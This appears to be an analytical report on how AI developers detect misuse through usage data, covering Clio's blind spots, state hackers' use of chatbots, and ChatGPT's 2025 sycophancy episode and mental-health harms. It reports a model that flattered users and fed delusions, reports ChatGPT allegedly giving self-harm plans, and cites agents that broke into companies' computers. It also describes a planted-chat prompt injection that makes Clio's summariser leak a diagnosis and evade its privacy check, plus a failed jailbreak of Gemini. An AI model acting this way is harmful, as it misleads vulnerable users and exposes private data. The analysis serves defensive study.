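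Anthropic also let outsiders use the tool. It reported in August 2026 that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team examined whether people delegate work to AI when it affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The team found that over half of the conversations involved delegating it, especially legal and financial questions, though in nearly three-quarters people set the direction and Claude assisted.

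These percentages depend on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential and on how the question was worded. The outside teams could not read the conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative chats. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had distorted the answers.

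Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises the teams on the tool's weaknesses. If a question asks Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The instructions for naming groups favour clear descriptions of harm, so a group's title can sound worse than the typical conversation in it, and agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence, and free-form groups for understanding what each category contains. It also warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to conversation topics, and that the 2024 work did not validate judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

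Anthropic in effect advises using OpenAI's method for counting and its own for discovery. A developer revising a threat model would need both. It might first notice an unfamiliar kind of fraud in the grouped conversations, then write a yes-or-no question about it and track how often the answer is yes each month.

### Why a plot by three people disappears

Suppose that three people are planning a biological attack and use three accounts to ask Claude for help with laboratory work. Between them they hold 60 conversations in a week. Suppose also that Anthropic analyses one million of that week's 50 million conversations, or 2%. (All these numbers are invented.)

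Clio drops groups that are too small, but Anthropic does not publish the minimum sizes. It also does not publish the number of groups it uses, because that could reveal how much coordinated activity would escape notice. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of the system with a minimum of 50 conversations per group, and this example uses the same figure.

In the best case for the analyst, the sample includes all 60 conversations, and they are so alike that they form their own group. The group exceeds the minimum of 50 conversations but comes from only three accounts. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts, so that nobody can use its reports to identify a few people. It therefore deletes the group before anyone sees it, and would do so even if the plotters held 6,000 conversations.

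It is far more likely that the sample contains only one or two of the conversations, since 2% of 60 is 1.2. That is too few to form a group, so they join the nearest large one, perhaps a thousand conversations headed "Explain microbiology concepts and laboratory methods". Claude reads a random 50 summaries to describe that group, so each of the plotters' conversations has a 5% chance of being among them. Even if one is, the description is supposed to fit most of the group, so the analyst sees only a group of conversations about learning microbiology.

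The safety version of Clio has no minimum sizes, which removes the first obstacle. But it still works from samples, and with these numbers there is a 30% chance that the sample contains none of the plotters' conversations. Staff can improve the odds by screening all the traffic for a subject before grouping it, but the conversations that pass the screen must still look suspicious to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. To find such cases, a developer needs classifiers that examine every conversation as it happens and investigators who follow up on individual accounts.

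The spam network was visible because it was large, as spam must be to make money, but a catastrophic attack doesn't need a large network. An aggregate report would look the same with or without our three plotters, so a report that shows no sign of such people should not lower anyone's estimate of how many there are.

### The privacy objection

Annamalai and colleagues found a way to exploit Clio's minimum group size, which is meant to protect users. They imagine an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn that person's diagnosis. The attacker opens some accounts and submits 49 near-identical chats that contain the known details and hidden instructions for the models inside Clio. If Clio groups the target's chat with these 49, the group reaches the minimum of 50 and Clio keeps it. The hidden instructions then make the model that writes the group's description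 reveal the disease. Otherwise, the group is too small and Clio discards it, so the attacker learns that the attempt failed.

The researchers tried this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 WildChat conversations and 100 invented patients. A cautious version of the attack guessed only when it found a disease in the description. When the copy ran on Claude models, this version named a disease for 17 of the 100 patients, all correctly. With other companies' models, it named one for up to 65. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the attack on Claude still worked for 2% of patients. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers studied it separately and found that it missed major leaks. They also found a way to disguise the result as a harmless request to write a paper about the disease and covid-19.

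Anthropic replies that such an attack is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The company publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be picked in random sampling and then get past automated and human reviewers. Anthropic also hired a team at Imperial College London to attack the data from the 2026 studies. In two weeks, with $1,000 of Claude credit, the team failed to identify any user, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project.

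Annamalai and colleagues answer that the Imperial test assumed the attacker was an outsider. Now that Anthropic gives researchers access, a researcher or an acquaintance could know a study's design in advance. That criticism is fair, but sampling remains a serious obstacle to the attack. In the 2% sample from the earlier example, the attacker would need to plant about 2,450 chats to expect 49 to be included, and the target's own chat would be included only one time in 50. The danger to any particular person seems small, but it would grow if companies published many studies or analysed all their traffic, which they would have to do to catch rarer kinds of misuse.

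Both obvious remedies make the blind spot larger. After the Imperial findings, Anthropic plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users per group, and Urania's results suggest that differential privacy would remove many smaller topics. A company can limit this loss by keeping a separate system for safety work, as Anthropic does, but then users have to trust the company's controls on who sees the results.

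### Who is missing from the data

The results in the Clio paper cover only individual users of Claude's free and paid consumer plans, not business customers or API users. The three outside studies of 2026 left out the same groups. This is a significant gap for threat models because someone who wants to automate fraud or hacking has good reason to use the API. Anthropic's safety runs include some API traffic, but not traffic from trusted organisations with zero data retention.

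As its models improved, Anthropic came to see that exception as a danger. From 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it kept all prompts and answers from its most capable class of models for 30 days on every platform, even for organisations that had arranged zero retention. That September, it explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that some recent misuse had involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. A thief can misuse the account of a trustworthy bank, and the theft is hard to notice without watching for abnormal traffic.

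The same announcement softened the rule with a new arrangement, in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls but safeguards can still use them to detect misuse. Until the arrangement was ready, eligible customers could have zero retention on two of the affected models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. OpenAI has promised approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models, and is developing a system to detect misuse spread across many requests without its staff reading the prompts.

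Developers cannot retain conversations with open-weight models that people run on their own computers. People who most fear being watched have the strongest reason to use these models, so careful attackers are probably overrepresented among their users. Even when companies do record conversations, a person can split a plan among several companies' models so that each company sees only a few harmless-looking questions.

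## The first abuse reports and the meaning of missing evidence, 2024 to mid-2025

Investigators who follow individual accounts have a better chance of finding a careful attacker than analysts who study totals. In 2024 AI companies began to publish their investigators' findings. Until mid-2025 these reports described plenty of misuse but nothing close to a catastrophe, and some readers took this as a sign that the catastrophic threat models were exaggerated. Whether the reports support this depends on how investigators find their cases.

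### How investigators build a case

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes the groups in more detail. One of them, which Microsoft calls Crimson Sandstorm, probably has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and has attacked defence, shipping and healthcare organisations since at least 2017.

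The signal that started this investigation came from outside the AI model. Microsoft tracks more than 300 malicious groups, including 160 that work for states and 50 ransomware gangs, and studies the online identities and servers each one uses. It told OpenAI about activity from infrastructure it had already tied to these groups, and OpenAI looked for matching activity on its own platform.

Investigators then work out what the accounts were for. Many of Crimson Sandstorm's requests, such as help with error messages or website code, would look ordinary from anyone. But the group also asked for a phishing email that posed as one from an international development agency, another that would draw prominent feminists to a website it had built, and code to help it evade detection on a victim's computer. Together, the requests look like preparation for a break-in.

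The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that this kind of investigation is much easier than building a model that refuses the right requests. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together, and can sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened.

The next step is attribution, or deciding who is behind the accounts, which can change how investigators interpret a request. Any engineering student might ask about satellite communication protocols, but Microsoft traced such questions to Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group that has hacked organisations connected with the war in Ukraine, and so interpreted them as possible research for military operations there.

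Finally, the company acts and tells others. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. Microsoft has promised that when it sees a malicious group using another company's AI, it will notify that company and share data so the company can check the finding and apply its own rules. Microsoft also listed nine ways attackers use or might use language models, such as researching targets and evading detection, as part of its work with MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

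This method works best on attackers who are already known. A commenter on *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, a LessWrong post about the announcement, doubted that OpenAI would have found the groups without Microsoft.

### What the early reports found

The findings from this period are now dated because both the models and the attackers' habits have changed. The five groups mostly looked up public information, translated documents, fixed errors in code and asked for simple programs. Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese group, used the model rather like a search engine, and the model refused when the group asked for code that seemed malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) found this consistent with earlier tests with outside security experts, in which GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious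 hacking beyond what public tools without AI could already do. Microsoft also reported finding no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, but that finding does not cover other models.

In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company had stopped five influence operations in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and a commercial company in Israel ran the fifth. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign has spread, published by the Brookings Institution. None scored above 2, the score for campaigns that post on several platforms without reaching real communities. The model helped the operators produce more text, with fewer language mistakes, than they could have written alone, but it did not bring them an audience. Some published the model's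 refusal messages by mistake.

The cases partly confirmed OpenAI's suspicion, formed with GPT-3, that short posts might matter more than long articles. One Russian operation used the model to write brief political comments for Telegram, and some networks used it to write replies to their own posts to make those posts look popular. But the Iranian operation used the model to write and translate long articles for its website.

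OpenAI continued the series with *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) in October and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) the following February.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google looked for misuse in media reports instead. For *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), they collected 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024, using keyword searches and a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites. Two of the researchers independently read each report and noted the tactics involved, and the team recorded the goal of the misuse where it could.

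Nearly nine in ten cases involved people using a system's ordinary abilities, such as voice cloning, rather than attacking the system. The most common tactic was impersonation. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with scammers who used AI to pose as colleagues. Some cases involved several tactics, so the study's table of goals has 249 entries. Attempts to sway public opinion make up 27% of entries, money-making schemes 21% and fraud 18%. Three entries concern cyberattacks. Four concern terrorism or extremism, and all four involve fake online personas or mass-produced content. The table has no heading for biological or chemical weapons.

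Marchal and colleagues drew their sample from press reports, which are a poor guide to hidden crimes. They acknowledge that reporters favour sensational stories, that covert operations may go unreported, and that companies may keep technical attacks private. Their figures are best read as a ranking of the misuse that the public noticed.

Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) in January 2025. Its investigators had searched the web version of Gemini, Google's chatbot, for state-backed groups they already tracked, using human analysts and a language model to review the prompts. They found hackers from more than 20 countries. Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use, much of it to support phishing. Chinese hackers asked the sort of questions an IT administrator might ask. North Korean hackers drafted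 cover letters and researched jobs, probably to help place secret IT workers in Western companies.

Google concluded that attackers were becoming more productive but were not developing new capabilities. It compared skilled hackers' use of AI to their use of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two ready-made hacking toolkits. Attempts to get past Gemini's protections were crude. One group pasted in a publicly available jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules, and asked for a program that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group gave up. Fortune (2025) repeated Google's main finding, that hackers had not been able to generate novel attack methods with the chatbot.

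### The argument that the danger is exaggerated

Google wrote its report partly to correct the discussion of AI in cyberattacks, much of which it said was confined to theoretical research that did not necessarily reflect what attackers were doing. It said AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". Marchal and colleagues also contrasted fears of sophisticated attacks with the simple misuse they had found. Readers could easily conclude from these reports that catastrophic threat models are exaggerated.

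That view has support beyond the absence of reported harm. The hackers in Google's report had money, skilled staff and a strong motive, and between them they used Gemini at every stage of an attack, so they were well placed to discover whether it could remove a serious bottleneck. They used it to debug code, translate documents and read up on published software flaws, which they could already do without it. The tests on GPT-4 had supported the same conclusion. Small or failed attacks would also probably come before a catastrophic one, and the reports contained no sign of such precursors.

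*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, gives a reason to expect the pattern to last. It treats AI as a technology that society can manage much as it has managed others, rather than as a potentially uncontrollable superintelligence. They argue that whether an ability is harmful depends on how someone combines it with other steps. A phishing attack might involve scanning social media, picking targets, writing persuasive messages and using stolen passwords. Writing a persuasive email is not malicious in itself, and the model has no information showing whether the email is for marketing or fraud.

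The most effective defences therefore come later in the attack chain. Email filters, browser protections and staff training stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Governments can control the purchase of dangerous materials to prevent a biological attack. Defenders can use AI too, and Google has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. On this account, a model that makes one step easier will rarely determine whether an attack succeeds, as the early reports seemed to show.

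In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They do not claim that a lack of incidents proves safety. Their better-known argument that AI will spread slowly through the economy does not apply to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. They accept that AI may favour attackers for a time, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they want stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm than for those based on demonstrated harm, especially where better defences would be enough. Under that rule, it matters a great deal whether a lack of demonstrated harm means that no harm is occurring.

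Critics reject the idea that dangers must appear early. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the view that society shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this would show AI resembles earlier technologies.

### What the reports could not see

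Investigators mostly looked where they already had leads. Google searched Gemini's records for groups it was tracking. That search would have missed new groups, as well as known groups' use of open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI's February 2025 report describes suspected Chinese operators who appeared to have used, or tried to use, another American company's models as well as OpenAI's. Each company may therefore have seen only part of the operators' activity.

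Even when a company has the whole conversation, it may not be able to tell how serious the case is. A request to fix a script looks the same whether the script later fails or helps shut down a hospital. OpenAI admitted in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate.

The finding of "no new capabilities" also partly reflected safeguards. Google said that Gemini's protections had restricted content that would have made the attackers more capable. If a developer relaxed its protections because the reports were reassuring, it would remove one of the reasons for the finding.

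The reports were also out of date when they appeared. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget (*Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*) that the research behind the January 2025 report had taken place over the course of 2024. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, investigators to find them, and companies to publish. By November 2025, Google was reporting that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using new kinds of AI-enabled malware in real operations. The earlier finding still held up fairly well for state-backed groups. As late as February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported no breakthrough capabilities among them. The May edition described a move towards using AI on an industrial scale.

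This lag matters most when a developer is deciding about its next model. Suppose that 100 novices attempt the ransom attack each year. With a model that only improves their emails, each has a 0.5% chance of success, so there is a 61% chance of no successful attacks that year. If the next model also gives them an even chance of writing a working program, each has a 6.25% chance of success, and we should expect about six successful attacks a year. An accurate record of a year without successful attacks would therefore provide almost no information about the new model.

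Anthropic drew a similar distinction in 2026. It used data on malicious users to describe the misuse of generally available models, and a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to show where hacking abilities were heading.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how reassuring a clean record should be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that serious misuse is occurring, and a 90% chance that a company would detect and report it if it were. The company then publishes a report that contains no serious cases.

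Suppose serious misuse is occurring in 500 of 1,000 situations like this one, and the company reports it in 450 of those 500. If the company never reports serious misuse by mistake, its reports mention none in the other 500 situations. That makes 550 reports that mention no serious misuse, and misuse is occurring in 50 of those cases. A report that mentions none therefore lowers the probability of serious misuse from 50% to about 9%.

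If the company would detect and report serious misuse only 30% of the time, it misses 350 of the 500 cases. Misuse is then occurring behind 350 of 850 silent reports, or about 41%. The report has hardly changed anything. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *d* is the detection rate, the probability after a silent report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Detection rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
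|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

Two people can therefore read the same report that mentions no cases and still disagree, because they started from different probabilities or assume different detection rates. Such a report would lower a 50% estimate to 5% only if the company's detection rate were about 95%.

A reasonably good system can fall well short of that, because detection has several stages and each one misses some cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of serious misuse takes place on services that companies monitor, their systems flag 70% of that, investigators recognise 80% of the flagged cases as serious, and 90% of the recognised cases are reported in time. Each stage catches most of the cases that reach it, but only about 30% of serious misuse is reported in time. Zero data retention and open-weight models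 lower the share that companies monitor, and the delay before publication lowers the share that anyone hears about in time.

Several reports with no sign of a misuse are stronger evidence of its absence than one, but only if the reports are independent. Four independent reports, each with a 30% chance of catching the misuse, would lower a 50% estimate to about 19%. If all four companies would miss the attacker for the same reason, for example because the attacker runs an open-weight model at home, the other three reports add nothing to the first and the estimate stays at 41%. The early reports were not fully independent. Microsoft and OpenAI worked on the same cases, OpenAI shared technical clues with other companies, and both Microsoft and Google began with hackers they already knew.

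*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about a possible treaty that restricts the development of frontier models. It calls a period without AI incidents "weak evidence" for relaxing the restrictions, mainly because a safe record under the restrictions may not carry over to development without them. It adds that anyone who wanted to keep the treaty in force could cause incidents on purpose.

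### Looking for the detection rate

Developers have seldom published a detection rate, although how much an absence of reported misuse shows depends on that rate. OpenAI and Microsoft gave none with their announcements in 2024, though OpenAI said it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that year that companies were not open enough to provide reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, and named the joint work of Microsoft and OpenAI as a small exception. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* found in 2025 that the field still had no systematic way to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of risk.

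A classifier's accuracy score doesn't measure how much misuse goes undetected. It might catch 95% of the dangerous requests in a test set, but that figure doesn't cover requests sent to another company's model or plans split into harmless-looking questions. Split plans are a problem for the sceptics. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the parts of an attack look innocent on their own, a patient attacker who spreads them over many accounts will be hard to catch, so a lack of cases is weaker evidence that misuse is rare.

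A developer could measure part of the rate by having testers simulate attacks through ordinary accounts and counting how many its investigators find. It could also use other companies' tips. If Microsoft identifies ten groups that use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had already found three of them, then OpenAI's detection rate for such groups is about 30%. The February 2024 case could have provided a first, very rough estimate, but neither company said how many of the five groups OpenAI had noticed before Microsoft's help. That estimate would probably still have been too high for attackers in general, because groups Microsoft already knows about are likely to be easier to find than those nobody has noticed.

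## Harmful model behaviour that tests missed, 2025

Even a complete record of malicious use would miss harm in conversations where nobody is trying to misuse the model. OpenAI learned of two such problems with its chatbot ChatGPT in 2025. In April, a new version flattered people and encouraged their rash ideas. In October, the company published estimates suggesting that more than a million users a week showed signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI had designed its release tests mainly to catch dangerous abilities and malicious requests, not harm to users.

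### The sycophancy update

ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 whose personality and helpfulness OpenAI had adjusted several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and the weight on each one affects how the finished model behaves.

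The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, including ones to the model's memory of a user's earlier chats, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

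As a result, the model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It praised them too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the staff's unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

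The A/B test, a form of usage evidence, misled OpenAI because it measured approval. The company had just trained the model to win more approval, so a flattering model was bound to do well. The testers' unease was more informative because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes the withdrawal to user complaints. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of use tested the update on a very large scale.

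OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It said that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination (making things up) or deception could now block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence against the model was human judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Willison (2025), a software developer who thought OpenAI's first account lacked detail, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

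### Counting users in distress

OpenAI wrote that one of the biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it published figures on the most worrying conversations. Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, pointed out that the company's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The Decoder, a technology news site, used that total to calculate how many people the figures represented.

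| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. The two suicide figures are not directly comparable because the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

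To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and used a detection system to look for matches in production traffic. As with Anthropic's count of requests that broke its election rules, the conversations are so rare that small detection errors could greatly change the results. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week, most of the 560,000 in the first row. If it missed many people who were ill, the true number could be much higher. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its announcement gave no error rates. It warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

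At the same rate, an app with 10,000 weekly users would have about seven showing signs of psychosis or mania, and its staff might never notice them. ChatGPT has so many users that a flaw affecting only a small share of this group would still reach many people. If it gave a harmful answer to 1% of the 560,000, that would be 5,600 people a week, all of them probably less able than usual to recognise bad advice.

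The table omits the number of people who received a harmful answer because OpenAI published only the improvement. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% for the first two groups and about 80% for the third. OpenAI also tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. On the psychosis and mania set, the share of inadequate answers fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of nearly 90%, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic. The cut for emotional reliance was also larger in the tests than in real traffic, while the two were close for suicide. The test sets contain unusually hard cases, so the results should not match real traffic exactly, but a developer with only the tests would have overestimated how well the update worked.

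Deciding what counts as an inadequate answer is also hard. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, and when several of them judged the same answers, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the distress

OpenAI said that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so a product with more users will have more users who are ill. In November, Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits that instead blame the product, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

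The October figures are compatible with both views. If 0.07% of ChatGPT's users would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week anyway, the chatbot caused none of the 560,000 cases. If the rate without ChatGPT would have been 0.05%, the chatbot caused 160,000 of them. Nobody can measure the rate without ChatGPT in the same way, because OpenAI's system detects signs of illness only in ChatGPT conversations. Clinical surveys count diagnoses or symptoms rather than signs in conversations.

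In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a four-week MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less. This comparison of heavy and light users doesn't establish cause either, because lonely people may choose to spend more time with a chatbot.

A developer can test whether one version of a model does more harm than another by randomly assigning users to versions and counting signs of distress instead of thumbs-up clicks. The trial has to be large. If a new version raised the rate of psychotic or manic signs from 0.07% to 0.09%, a trial with 10,000 users on each version would find about seven cases against nine, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million users on each, it would find about 700 against 900, which is very unlikely to be chance. OpenAI could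 have made a cruder comparison between the days before and after it released the sycophantic update, but neither of its accounts reports one. Even a very large randomised trial comparing versions would not show whether using any of them is worse than using none.

### Would better tests have been enough?

OpenAI's release tests in early 2025 were poorly suited to finding either problem. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. They included some questions about suicide and health, but nothing on flattery or emotional dependence. The A/B test was too small to detect a rare harm, even if OpenAI had been counting cases of it.

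Much of the harm also builds up over many messages. The Florida Attorney General's complaint alleges that Allan Brooks began by chatting with ChatGPT about mathematics, and that over several weeks it persuaded him that he had broken modern cryptography and that a security agency was probably watching him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reportedly found from the logs that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Most of those compliments would look harmless to a tester who read them one at a time.

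Whether an answer does harm can also depend on the reader's mental state. "Trust your instincts" is reasonable advice for someone choosing between two jobs but terrible advice for someone with the delusion that their family is spying on them. Test writers have to imagine users with delusions and how they would respond to several weeks of encouragement. User ratings don't help much, because these users may well give a thumbs-up to answers that support their delusions.

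Still, OpenAI could probably have found these problems by testing. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI wrote tests for the problems once it decided they mattered, and in October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, released more than three months after the sycophancy episode, gave satisfactory answers to only 27% of the difficult psychosis and mania conversations. If OpenAI had written that test a few months earlier, it would have had a clear warning.

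Outsiders found problems of this kind without seeing any production traffic. In one study cited in Florida's complaint, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. In another, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that, 90% of the time, chatbots including ChatGPT supported a depressed teenager's plan to spend a month in her bedroom without human contact. Testers can evidently expose some bad answers by posing as vulnerable users.

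This argument is strongest for sycophancy, because flattery is visible in single answers and some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed that something was wrong. It is weaker for the October findings, because OpenAI built its tests of long conversations from real-world scenarios, which it could not have done as well without records of use. A test also can't show how many people are in the situation it simulates, although by 2026 developers were replaying real conversations before a model's release to try to forecast how often it would misbehave. In 2025, OpenAI could probably have discovered from tests alone that its models handled delusions badly, but it needed usage data to learn that the problem might affect half a million people a week.

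### The state lawsuits of 2026

OpenAI's conversation logs can show that a user talked about suicide, but not whether that person later died. Families, journalists and lawyers supplied much of that information. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy, for instance, began with a New York Times article about people whom chatbots had sent "spiraling". In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding that they protect users from "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) says the letter went to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and cited many incidents of harm, particularly to vulnerable people.

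On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint relies on private lawsuits, press reports and outside studies, and accuses the company of calling ChatGPT safe while ignoring known dangers. It cites the case of Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide after long conversations in which, it alleges, ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was investigating the company, which said it was cooperating.

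Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states share lawyers and large passages of text, but each filed in its own courts. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and they cite agents that broke into other companies' computers.

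The states and OpenAI disagree about why the model was sycophantic. Florida calls the sycophancy a design feature meant to draw people into longer conversations and more expensive subscriptions, whereas OpenAI describes it as an unintended result of changes to its reward signals. OpenAI's account partly supports both sides. The company did not set out to produce flattery, but it released the update because users liked it, despite some testers' doubts.

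Florida also links the April episode to deaths and delusions too loosely. It applies OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" to five users, including Raine, but that admission concerned the late April update. According to the complaint, Raine died on the day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a talk. A recording of the talk came out on 15 April, so Raine died at least ten days before the update reached everyone. If ChatGPT contributed to his death, it was an earlier version, and withdrawing the update would not have removed the danger.

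The cases in the complaints are allegations, and lawyers chose them because they were terrible, so they can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. But they describe what the chatbot wrote over weeks or months and what happened to the person afterwards, which prevalence figures don't. For a developer revising its tests, one complete history of that kind may be more useful than a more precise estimate of how many users are in distress.

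OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, had found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. California filed its own suit in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

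## Cyber misuse and the revised cyber threat model, August 2025 to November 2026

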